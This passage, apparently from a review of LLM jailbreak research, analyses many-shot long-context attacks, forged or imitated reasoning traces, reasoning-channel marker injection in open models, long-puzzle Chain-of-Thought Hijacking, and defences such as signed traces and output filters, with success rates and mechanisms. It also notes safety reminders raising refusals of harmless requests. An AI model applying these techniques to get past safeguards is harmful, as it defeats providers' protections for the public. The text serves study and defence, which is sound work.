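| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

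(The study gives two figures for Grok's final refusal rate. The abstract puts it at about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the original 80%.)

Length alone can therefore change how often a model refuses, but not always in the attacker's favour. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but at 200,000 tokens it couldn't complete harmless tasks either, so it would have been little use to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, and the researchers suspect that something other than its safety training caused many of those refusals. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became more useful to an attacker, completing slightly more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

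GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost their abilities more slowly when the padding came before the task, as it would if an agent had already been working for a long time. Coherent text, such as fiction or encyclopaedia articles, reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens did. A safety test that uses only short prompts would miss all of these changes, and one that counts only refusals could lead evaluators to rate an agent as safe when it is only confused.

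### Are long attacks too costly or too easy to detect?

The attack costs little for anyone with an API account. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million input tokens, a 70,000-token prompt costs 21 cents. A model without safety training can write the examples, and Kim and colleagues collected theirs from public datasets. An attacker can also reuse one varied set of examples for many questions, and combining the attack with another jailbreak reduces the number of examples needed.

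A better argument against long attacks is that shorter ones may work just as well, as Liu's fabricated tool histories did with GPT-5.4. The long-context experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, so their success rates may not apply to current models.

Detection is a more serious obstacle, because the prompt contains hundreds of harmful answers in plain text. A filter that reads the whole input has many chances to notice one, but it would have to let through similar prompts from honest developers, such as someone building a moderation tool who includes hundreds of abusive messages as examples. A filter that only looks for repeated user and assistant labels is easy to evade. The attack still worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

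Harmless filler would give such a filter less to find, but it wouldn't hide the final question or the jailbreak instruction that Kim and colleagues placed at the start of the prompt. With an open-weight model, no provider checks the input, so any protection has to come from the model's training, which the attacker can undo.

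## Visible reasoning: traces that attackers can read and imitate

A many-shot prompt needs hundreds of examples, but a short passage may be enough against a reasoning model if it resembles the model's own thinking. Such a model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers, and this trace becomes part of the text that the answer continues.

Providers also train reasoning models to use the trace for safety. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains a model on examples of reasoning about safety policies so that it considers the rules before answering. This is useful for requests that call for judgement. For example, *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI policy that allowed general information about harmful topics for education, but not specific details, so the model had to work out how much a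 teacher needed to know.

If $x$ is the input, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the model generates the two in sequence:

$$p(r,a\mid x)=p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r).$$

The model considers the rules while writing $r$, then writes $a$ based on both the request and $r$. A trace that ends with a decision to refuse nearly always leads to a refusal. An attacker who can influence or replace the trace can therefore influence the answer.

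### Reading, imitating and writing

Providers differ in how much of the trace they reveal. DeepSeek-R1 displayed all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Anthropic now don't give access to the raw text, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI returns a summary only on request, as does Anthropic for its recent models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace.

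An attacker can use traces in three ways, which need different access:

| Use | Access needed | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a trace | A display of the trace, or a copy of the model | Its own trace and answer |
| Imitating a trace in a message | Any way to send the model text | Its own trace and answer, after seeing the imitation |
| Writing into the reasoning channel | Control over the markers around the trace | Usually just the answer |

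Imitating reasoning traces requires the least access, since an attacker needs only a chat box. Ye and colleagues also put forged reasoning into tool outputs, which a third party can sometimes reach.

Suppose a model notices a problem with 98% of harmful requests while reasoning, refuses those, and complies with the rest. An imitation that cut the 98% to 5% would raise compliance from 2% to 95%. An attacker who writes the trace skips the check entirely, and the only remaining protection is whatever caution the model shows while writing its answer. (Another kind of attack, which Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, makes the model's own reasoning very long.)

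### Imitating the work, not the verdict

Kuo and colleagues wrote 50 requests on ten subjects, from economic crime to terrorism. In each, the user claims to teach a group such as police officers or therapists and asks for criminal strategies. The researchers chose requests that OpenAI's o1 refused, which partly explains why few succeed on o1 without an attack.

They divide a trace into a *justification* phase, in which the model considers whether the rules allow an answer, and an *execution* phase, in which it works out the answer.

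The researchers first took o1's displayed justification, reversed its verdict and added the altered version to the request, but o1 still refused. They then imitated the execution phase, and this attack usually worked. For each harmful request, they asked o1 a related harmless question, collected the thoughts it displayed, and adapted them to the harmful request.

In the earlier detective novel example, a model that must not reveal the ending would normally begin by considering the rule against spoilers. A forged note saying that the rule permits an answer draws attention to the rule, and the model can check the claim and reject it. A forged execution phase omits the rule and looks like notes from someone already comparing the suspects' alibis, so the easiest way to continue is to compare more. Kuo and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of information theory, but call it an analogy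 rather than a proof.

Ye and colleagues offer more direct evidence about the mechanism by measuring how far a model internally represented forged reasoning as its own. This measure predicted, before the model generated any tokens, whether the attack would succeed.

Kuo and colleagues' results are below. Each figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so retries don't inflate it. The plain requests already include the educational pretext.

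| Model | Plain request | With imitated reasoning | Main source of the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% | o1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% | o1 |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% | o1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |

The study is best known for the claim that refusals fell from 98% to under 2%. The 98% figure is o1's refusal rate in January 2025, but the study claims rates under 2% only "in some cases". On average, 5.4% of the attacks on o1 failed, either because it refused or because it gave a harmless answer, such as advice on preventing the crime. Its average refusal rate under attack was therefore at most 5.4%, but the study doesn't report that rate separately.

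The answers were also detailed, and o1's averaged 4.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5. An older jailbreak that disguises the request as a cipher succeeded in 32% of attempts on o1, but the responses averaged only 0.50 on the same scale.

The imitated reasoning contains part of an outline for the answer, and an outline might help in any style. The study lacks a control that sends the same outline as ordinary prose, which would show how much the resemblance to a trace matters.

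### Does the target have to show its reasoning?

The o3-mini API displayed no reasoning when Kuo and colleagues tested it through OpenAI's early-access programme, so they reused the imitations based on o1. These succeeded in 98% of attempts on o3-mini. The study describes this result as weaker than the one for o1 and recommends traces tailored to each model, but its figures show a higher success rate for o3-mini. However, o3-mini also answered more of the plain requests, so the higher rate doesn't show that o1's traces suited it better.

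So the target's own trace doesn't have to be visible if a related model displays one. It is less clear how well the attack works without an authentic trace to copy. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, using imitations written by a small model from a different family. It succeeded on only 5% to 21% of requests, depending on the benchmark. The attack could need authentic traces, but gpt-oss-20b may also be more resistant than o1. The reconstruction may also have been poor, since Kuo's team hadn't released the code for making the imitations. A better test would attack one model with its own traces, traces from a related model and traces from an unrelated model.

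Visible traces clearly helped attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models often answered the plain requests, so Kuo and colleagues could take the trace from a successful run and send it back with the same request. In one example, Gemini supplied two to four criminal strategies per run over five runs. When the researchers sent back the trace from a run with four, Gemini consistently supplied at least four. An attacker who can read traces can therefore run a request several times, choose the best result and reuse its trace to get that result reliably.

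For the two requests that each of these models always refused, the researchers used imitations based on o1 to get a first harmful answer, then switched to the target's own trace from that answer.

DeepSeek-R1 also often displayed a harmful answer before a moderation system replaced it with a refusal, so a user who saved the text as it appeared could keep both the answer and the reasoning behind it. Hiding the trace would still leave the answer exposed, because the moderation system checked the output too late.

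### Writing the trace of an open model

With an open-weight model, an attacker can do more than imitate. The chat template is public, including the reserved marker tokens that open and close the reasoning. Chen and colleagues used these markers in two of their four attacks:

- *Enforced Stage Transition* inserts a short, finished trace that approves the request, so that the model goes straight to its answer.
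- *Reasoning Hijack* inserts a detailed plan for the answer, so that the model carries the plan out.

They concentrated on gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model refused every plain request in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Enforced Stage Transition succeeded on 62% of the same requests and Reasoning Hijack on 91%, averaged over four automatic judges.

In a separate test, an empty trace between the markers succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 67% for the full text, so the content matters. Its position probably does too. Kuo's team had found that a forged approval failed when they sent it to o1 in a message, where the model could treat it as a claim by the user. In the reasoning channel of gpt-oss-20b, the forged approval takes the place of the model's own conclusion.

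Chen and colleagues confirmed this by feeding gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning back to it as input, with every token in its original position. The model's next-token predictions were identical, and had to be the same because they depend only on the tokens the model receives. If an attacker can reproduce a genuine trace exactly, the model therefore has no way to recognise the forgery.

The effect isn't specific to safety. When the researchers inserted faulty reasoning before 20 factual questions, the model gave the wrong answer to 16.

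A model can still refuse after a forged trace if its training also makes it cautious when answering. Enforced Stage Transition succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on less than 2% of the StrongREJECT requests, but Reasoning Hijack succeeded on 42%.

The study's claim of success rates above 90% across several model families is too broad. It holds for gpt-oss and two small models with special safety training. On Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Reasoning Hijack's success rates ranged from 28% to 74%, with no plain-request baseline for comparison.

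### From open models to closed APIs

These results don't transfer directly to a closed API, because the provider's software adds the markers and can remove any that a client types. The third of the four attacks uses the model's internal calculations, which the client can't see, to search for an effective string of tokens.

Chen and colleagues simulated part of this protection by stripping the markers from gpt-oss-20b's input. Enforced Stage Transition then almost never worked, though a version rewritten without markers succeeded on about a third of requests. The study's main text reports an 85% success rate for Reasoning Hijack despite the stripping, but this figure comes from the most lenient judge. The rate was 50% when judged with Llama Guard and 24% with HarmBench's classifier.

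An API doesn't provide this protection automatically. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, a service that connects clients to many hosted models. Enforced Stage Transition succeeded on 88% of the StrongREJECT requests, so the host apparently passed the markers through.

A revised version of the study adds three closed models, with 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Enforced Stage Transition was impossible without the markers. Reasoning Hijack could still be tried as an imitation:

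| Model | Success rate | Average harm score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 65% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 14 |

The threshold for success was very low: a response only had to score more than 10 out of 100. Claude averaged 14 across all 100 responses, so even if every failure scored zero, its 38 successes averaged no more than 37. The researchers report no baseline for plain requests to these models, so some of the successes may have occurred without the forged reasoning.

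Ye and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence. Their version of the attack, CoT Forgery, succeeded on 60% of requests to frontier models that almost never complied without it. This supports H-CoT's main finding on newer models, but it isn't an exact replication because Ye and colleagues used different requests and wrote their own forgeries.

### Hiding, summarising and signing

Kuo and colleagues recommend that providers hide the model's safety reasoning, and they praise OpenAI for blanking out o3-mini's displayed thoughts on some dangerous requests. But their attack on o1 used execution thoughts from harmless questions rather than safety reasoning, and this measure would leave those thoughts visible. Showing only summaries wouldn't have stopped the attack either, since o1's displayed thoughts were already summaries.

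Hiding the whole trace gives an attacker less to copy and less feedback on failed attempts. Anthropic also tries to keep the reasoning out of replies. It says that if a client asks one of several recent Claude models to repeat its internal reasoning, the API may refuse and return "reasoning_extraction" as the category. Hiding a new model's trace doesn't take away what attackers have already learned from older models or can read in open ones.

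Encryption and signatures address the problem of clients writing into the reasoning channel. When a client sends a conversation back, the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue, especially between function calls. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has the client carry this reasoning in encrypted form:

1. The server encrypts the full trace and puts it in a field called `signature`.
2. The client sends this field back unchanged with the next request.
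3. The server checks that Claude generated the trace, then decrypts it for the model.

If the API returns a trace with no readable text, the server ignores any text the client adds to the empty field.

Such a signature shows who wrote a trace but not which conversation it came from, so a client might get a genuine trace for a harmless question and attach it to a different conversation. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, add a check that should prevent this. If the client changes the system message, the function descriptions or an earlier message, the traces that follow no longer pass, and the API can reject the request.

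This resembles the signed replies that Russinovich and Salem proposed, but it protects less of the history. The check applies only when a client sends traces back. Outside function calling, a client can leave them out and still invent earlier assistant turns.

Anthropic has also blocked two ways to bypass a model's reasoning. Models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject prefilled answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models also reject forced calls, which rules out the setting used in Wu's attack. On Claude models that accept forced calls, the response starts with the call and contains no reasoning, including any about safety. Anthropic doesn't give safety as the reason for these changes.

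None of these checks stops an imitation in a user's message. A signature can't expose it as a forgery, because the user did write the message. Kuo and colleagues suggest separating the core request from any text that resembles reasoning, and discarding that text if the request is dangerous. They didn't test this, and it would depend on recognising the core request correctly.

### What users and researchers lose

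OpenAI and Anthropic bill clients for the full reasoning trace, even when they return only a short summary or nothing. A developer investigating an agent's mistake has only the summary to go on. At Anthropic, a different model writes that summary, so an odd statement in it could come from either model. OpenAI may also require organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models.

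In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent for its reasoning. He found a 600-character signature and no text. The log was on his computer, but only Anthropic had the key to the signature. He reports that full traces require an enterprise agreement. According to Anthropic's current guide, no display setting returns them.

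Without the full trace, outside researchers lose a way to check a model for danger. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that if a trace faithfully reflects how a model reaches a decision, monitoring it could reveal unsafe intentions before they cause harm. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but outsiders have to trust that it does. The same study warns that traces can be misleading or even fabricated, so even full access wouldn't establish what a model was really doing.

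Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that leaving the trace out altogether lets the answer start sooner. It doesn't specify the misuse. Jailbreaks are one possibility, but developers can also train smaller reasoning models on the output of larger ones, so hiding traces may protect Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for withholding the raw text.

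## Long reasoning: whether more thinking strengthens or weakens refusal

An attacker can make a reasoning trace longer even when the trace is hidden. An API client can often choose a higher effort setting, and any user can include a problem that takes many steps to solve. The model then writes thousands of extra tokens before its answer, and these tokens influence the answer even when they are hidden.

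Extra reasoning makes a model safer against some attacks, but against others it makes no difference or makes the model more likely to comply. It should help if the model uses it to apply the rules, which is the aim of deliberative alignment.

### Attacks that fail when the model thinks longer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports attacks on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. As the model reasoned more, the attacker's success rate with many-shot prompts of any given length tended towards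 zero, and instructions planted in a web page stopped working in most settings.

These tasks have clear rules and one right answer. Results were more mixed for harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 of them with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning, but an automated attacker that could reword the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity rather than weak refusals. The attacker often removed the harmful intent, leaving a question that OpenAI's policies allowed, and the judge still counted the answer as harmful.

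Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview, without knowing which effort level they faced. They found 20 working prompts per level, and the researchers then tested prompts that worked at one level against the other levels.

| Effort level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
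| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The three middle levels hardly differed, and with only 20 successes at each, small differences could easily be due to chance. Even at the highest level, persistent testers got through after about 23 attempts.

The study also describes two attacks on the model's reasoning. A "think less" attack gets the model to cut its reasoning short, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. The provider can at least watch for unusually short traces. In "nerd sniping", the model gets stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length.

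So a higher effort setting made the models safer on average, but runs that were unusually long for their setting were less safe. Similarly, giving every student more time on an exam may raise the marks, even though the students who take far longer than their classmates are often the ones who are stuck. A study that only compares long traces with short ones can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that changes the effort setting.

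### A long puzzle before the harmful request

Zhao and colleagues designed Chain-of-Thought Hijacking to make a model reason at length about something harmless. The prompt contains a difficult puzzle followed by a harmful request. Another language model writes the prompt and revises it based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The attack doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning trace, and a provider that hides the text may still reveal its length by billing clients for the reasoning.

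The researchers tested 100 HarmBench requests on four closed models. For comparison, they also ran three earlier attacks on reasoning models, including H-CoT, which uses imitated reasoning.

| Model | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | Best of the three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

These black-box results show that the attack works, but not that long reasoning is the cause. The attack could also succeed because the prompt disguises the request as part of a puzzle, or because the attacking model can learn from failed attempts. The main experiments on these four models don't include a control that keeps the disguise but replaces the hard puzzle with one that can be solved quickly.

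In a test on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences could be chance, so the test showed no clear effect of effort in either direction. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning trace.

Their best behavioural evidence about length comes from testing s1-32B, an open model, on harmful requests with different amounts of reasoning. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. But the last condition changes the prompt as well as the length, and a request for detailed step-by-step work may itself encourage a model to comply.

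### Does the refusal signal fade?

Zhao and colleagues propose that the model's internal signal to refuse weakens as the trace fills with harmless text, an effect they call *refusal dilution*. They couldn't inspect the internals of the closed models, so they tested the idea mainly on the open-weight Qwen3-14B.

They first found a direction associated with refusal, using the same averaging method as Gupta's team. Removing this direction from the activations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it made the model refuse almost everything, and compliance with harmless requests fell from 94% to 1%. So in this model the direction does affect refusals. The strength of the signal is

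$$R=h\cdot v,$$

where $h$ is the model's activation at the last input token and $v$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

The researchers then put the same puzzle before every request and cut off the model's work on it at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the puzzle work grew longer, $R$ fell for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. Because the puzzle stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of a longer trace much better than the tests on closed models.

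It is tempting to explain the drop by simple arithmetic. A 50-token request is about 5% of the text when it sits beside 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 0.1% beside 47,000. But the team's measurements of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, suggest something else. They divided the attention on the harmful request, $H$, by the attention on the puzzle's wording in the prompt, $P$. If $s_t$ is the raw attention score of token $t$, this ratio is

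$$\frac{\sum_{t\in H}e^{s_t}/Z}{\sum_{t\in P}e^{s_t}/Z}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t\in P}e^{s_t}}.$$

$Z$ is the total over all tokens, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. A longer trace increases $Z$, but $Z$ cancels in the ratio, so extra tokens that only diluted the prompt would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio fell as the trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, which means the model was giving the request less weight relative to the puzzle. This looks more like distraction than dilution. If so, an equally long trace about the request might not have the same effect.

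Attention heads are the units that compute these weights. Zhao and colleagues also disabled six heads in which the ratio had fallen with length. This weakened $R$ more than disabling six random heads did, which suggests that those heads help maintain the signal. However, the experiment measured $R$ rather than how often the model refused.

Other studies of open models complicate the explanation. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, a 2025 study of poorly aligned reasoning models, found that many of them keep a strong internal tendency to refuse throughout their reasoning, then abruptly lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. This differs from gradual fading, but both could occur, since one study compares traces of different lengths and the other follows the signal through a trace. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that, in the models it covers, a direction computed by averaging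 only weakly predicted the decision to refuse, and no small set of attention heads accounted for refusal. Measuring refusal along a single direction may therefore work well for Qwen3-14B but miss much of what happens in other models.

There is also evidence that whether a model refuses is largely determined before it starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of the trace. Given one harmful request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier correctly distinguished them 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. After the first fifth of a trace, different continuations seldom led to different outcomes. Some traces appeared to switch between refusing and complying, but 71 to 92% of these switches had no significant effect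 on the answer.

If the decision comes so early, it isn't clear what a long puzzle would weaken. Perhaps the puzzle pushes the model towards compliance while the model reads the prompt. Running Ri and colleagues' classifier on puzzle prompts, before and after the model works on the puzzle, would help settle this.

### What a visible trace changes

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the function-calling attack, judged models' reasoning as well as their answers, whereas the work on o1 judged only the answers. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, they tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They prompted a model to continue if it stopped early and made it answer when it reached its budget.

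Judged by their answers, most models resisted prompt injection better when they reasoned longer. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the smallest reasoning budget and 75% at the largest. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, so the models had a clear rule to apply as they reasoned. Most models also got better at not revealing a secret key in their prompt. More reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget.

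The results reversed when the researchers looked for harmful or forbidden text in the trace. For prompt injection, the share of clean traces from R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its traces also leaked secret keys much more often. For harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20 to 40%.

The model writes the same trace whether or not anyone can read it, so these results don't mean that visibility makes it behave worse. Visibility only determines whether the attacker gets the trace. Some of the decline also follows from the measure, because adding text to a trace can never make it less likely to contain a harmful token. Small chances add up over a long trace, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If every token has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token is at least about 1% in a 100-token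 trace and 80% in a 16,000-token trace.

How much a visible reasoning trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. Leaking a secret key does the same damage in the trace as in the answer, and a trace can contain harmful instructions even if the answer is a refusal. Visibility matters less for prompt injection, because a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning usually has no effect. The exception is agents that call tools while reasoning, since those calls take effect even if the trace is hidden. When Wu and colleagues simulated such tools, the share of injections that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

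Hiding traces doesn't always work either. In a public contest, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Effort settings in newer tests

Two studies vary the effort setting on more recent models. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tests a jailbreak called the posterior attack. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) splits each harmful request into incomplete fragments, scatters them through a long book and asks a neutral question whose answer requires combining them. The table gives attack success rates. For the fragment attack, this is the share of responses that received the judge's maximum score for harm.

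| Attack | Model | No extra reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior attack | gpt-oss-20b | 98.7% | 91.2% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Posterior attack | GPT-5 | 99.0% | 33.7% | about 51.5% | about 51.5% |
| Fragments in 16,000 tokens | gpt-oss-20b | | 93% | 40% | 24% |
| Fragments in 64,000 tokens | gpt-oss-120b | | 88% | 60% | 37% |

More reasoning effort made the open models much more resistant to the attack. It also helped GPT-5 at first, but going beyond low effort made the model more vulnerable again. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 both wrote about 3,800 tokens of reasoning, yet the attack almost never worked on gpt-oss-20b and worked about half the time on GPT-5. The length of the reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds.

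The fragment attack shows one way reasoning can help. The harmful request is never stated, so the model has to assemble it before it can detect it. In 72.7% of cases at low effort, gpt-oss-20b combined the fragments without detecting that the result was harmful. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%. Fu and colleagues also tested newer closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only at standard settings, so GPT-5 is the newest closed model in these comparisons of reasoning effort.

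Other open models resist attacks better with less reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded least often with reasoning switched off. On StrongREJECT, the success rate fell fairly steadily as the cap on reasoning length was lowered from 1,024 tokens. Ri and colleagues found a similar split between model families. Switching reasoning on made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b became more cautious with both.

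Training may explain part of the split. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attack resembles its training data. A model that has learned to check requests against rules can use the extra reasoning to do that, while other models may use it to work out how to answer.

### Separating length, distraction and visibility

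Most of these findings are compatible if the effect of extra reasoning depends on what the model does with it. Reasoning should help when the rule is clear and the model uses its tokens to apply it, as in the maths tests. It should help less when the rule is ambiguous, and it may do harm when the model uses the tokens on an unrelated puzzle. *RAPO* (2026) offers some support, finding that traces that ended in refusal devoted a larger share of their text to safety than traces that ended in a successful jailbreak, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't show that writing about safety caused the refusals, since a model may write more about safety because it is about to refuse.

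Making a model think about safety can also make it refuse more harmless requests. Ri and colleagues used three published methods to add safety reminders or checks to the reasoning of Olmo-3-7B-Think. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%.

Research on accuracy also points to distraction. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares longer and shorter answers to the same questions. The longer answers were better on some benchmarks and worse on others when the input had no misleading material, but worse on all of them when it did. However, the models chose the lengths themselves, so a long answer could be a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

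An experiment on an open-weight model could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would use the same prompt, containing a puzzle and a request, each time and insert prepared traces of perhaps 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 tokens. Some traces would work on the puzzle. Others would discuss the request without reaching a verdict, because a stated verdict would largely decide the answer. The researchers would then let the model answer, count refusals and measure $R$. Refusals should fall with both kinds of trace if length itself weakens refusal, but mainly with the puzzle traces if distraction is responsible. Repeating the test with harmless requests would show whether the model could still answer.

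To test visibility, the researchers would need a separate experiment in which the model writes its own traces. They could score each run twice, once on the answer alone and once on the answer and trace together, to measure what a visible trace leaks. They could also give two attackers the same number of attempts and let only one read the traces, to measure how much the feedback helps. Outsiders can't insert traces into a closed model, but they could keep the disguise the same, vary the puzzle's difficulty and compare success rates with the number of reasoning tokens billed.

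## Training and filters meant to cover every channel

The attacks described so far use very different features, but most of them exploit at least one of three gaps in a provider's safeguards:

- The provider didn't train the model to refuse in that channel. For example, training a coding model to refuse in prose gave almost no protection once a grammar forced it to write code.
- The filter doesn't read the channel. This may be why Google's filter blocked some harmful requests disguised as code completion but none that Wu's team made through function calls.
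- The filter reads each part separately and misses what the parts mean together. Llama Guard caught most harmful requests written into a schema, but few that the attacker had split between the schema and the prompt.

### Training the model in more channels

A provider could add harmful requests from every channel to its refusal training, though it may not always need to. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, the models also declined to call a search tool for harmful requests and still handled harmless ones. Of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls, while Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers trained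 each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Reminding a model about safety is easier than retraining it. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with one that stated safety constraints. Among harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, the reminder cut the share that led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. Developers can protect their own applications with such a reminder, but an attacker calling the API directly will leave it out.

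Training also has to keep up with the product, because each new feature may be a channel where the model has never practised refusing.

### The argument for filtering outputs

A filter on the model's output seems to avoid this problem. The argument has three premises:

1. Every attack has to deliver harmful text to the attacker.
2. The provider sees all the text its model produces.
3. The filter recognises harmful text.

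If all three are true, the filter will block the answer no matter which channel the request arrives through, whether a schema, a document or a forged reasoning trace.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) support this view with a simple experiment in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", and trained three small models to avoid the word. With the better of two training methods, the models avoided it on every ordinary test question. The researchers then searched for strings of tokens that, when added to the questions, would make the models say "purple". With these strings, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training made the models resist such strings, but a new search found others that brought the avoidance rate back below 9%. A program that checks the output for "purple"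 can't fail in this way.

However, the experiment makes the third premise true by definition, because the filter has the exact criteria for harm. The experiment also covers only text that is harmful regardless of the input.

**Harmful actions.** The first premise fails for agents. In an example from Cartagena and Teixeira, the forbidden call contains little more than the name of a set of patient records. A hospital's own assistant might make the same call for good reasons. The harm depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which a filter can't detect from the text of the call.

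Fixed rules work better here. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote rules that specified who could call each tool and with what arguments, and a program blocked calls that broke them. This reduced leaks of personal information in all six models they tested. But the models attempted forbidden calls just as often as before, so any harmful call the rules missed could still go through. The program also judged one call at a time, and the researchers cite work in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences.

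Whoever writes such rules has to know what the tools do. The application's developer knows this, but the provider may not, because a client can give a function any name and description.

The second premise is true in a narrow sense, because the provider's servers generate every token. But a filter applied only to the reply misses anything the model writes in a function argument. In principle this is the easiest gap to close, because the provider could run the filter on the raw tokens before its software sorts them into replies, arguments and reasoning.

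**Encoded or split content.** The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. An attacker can ask the model to answer in code words or to scatter the answer among harmless text, though this usually makes the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32.3%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

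### Constitutional Classifiers

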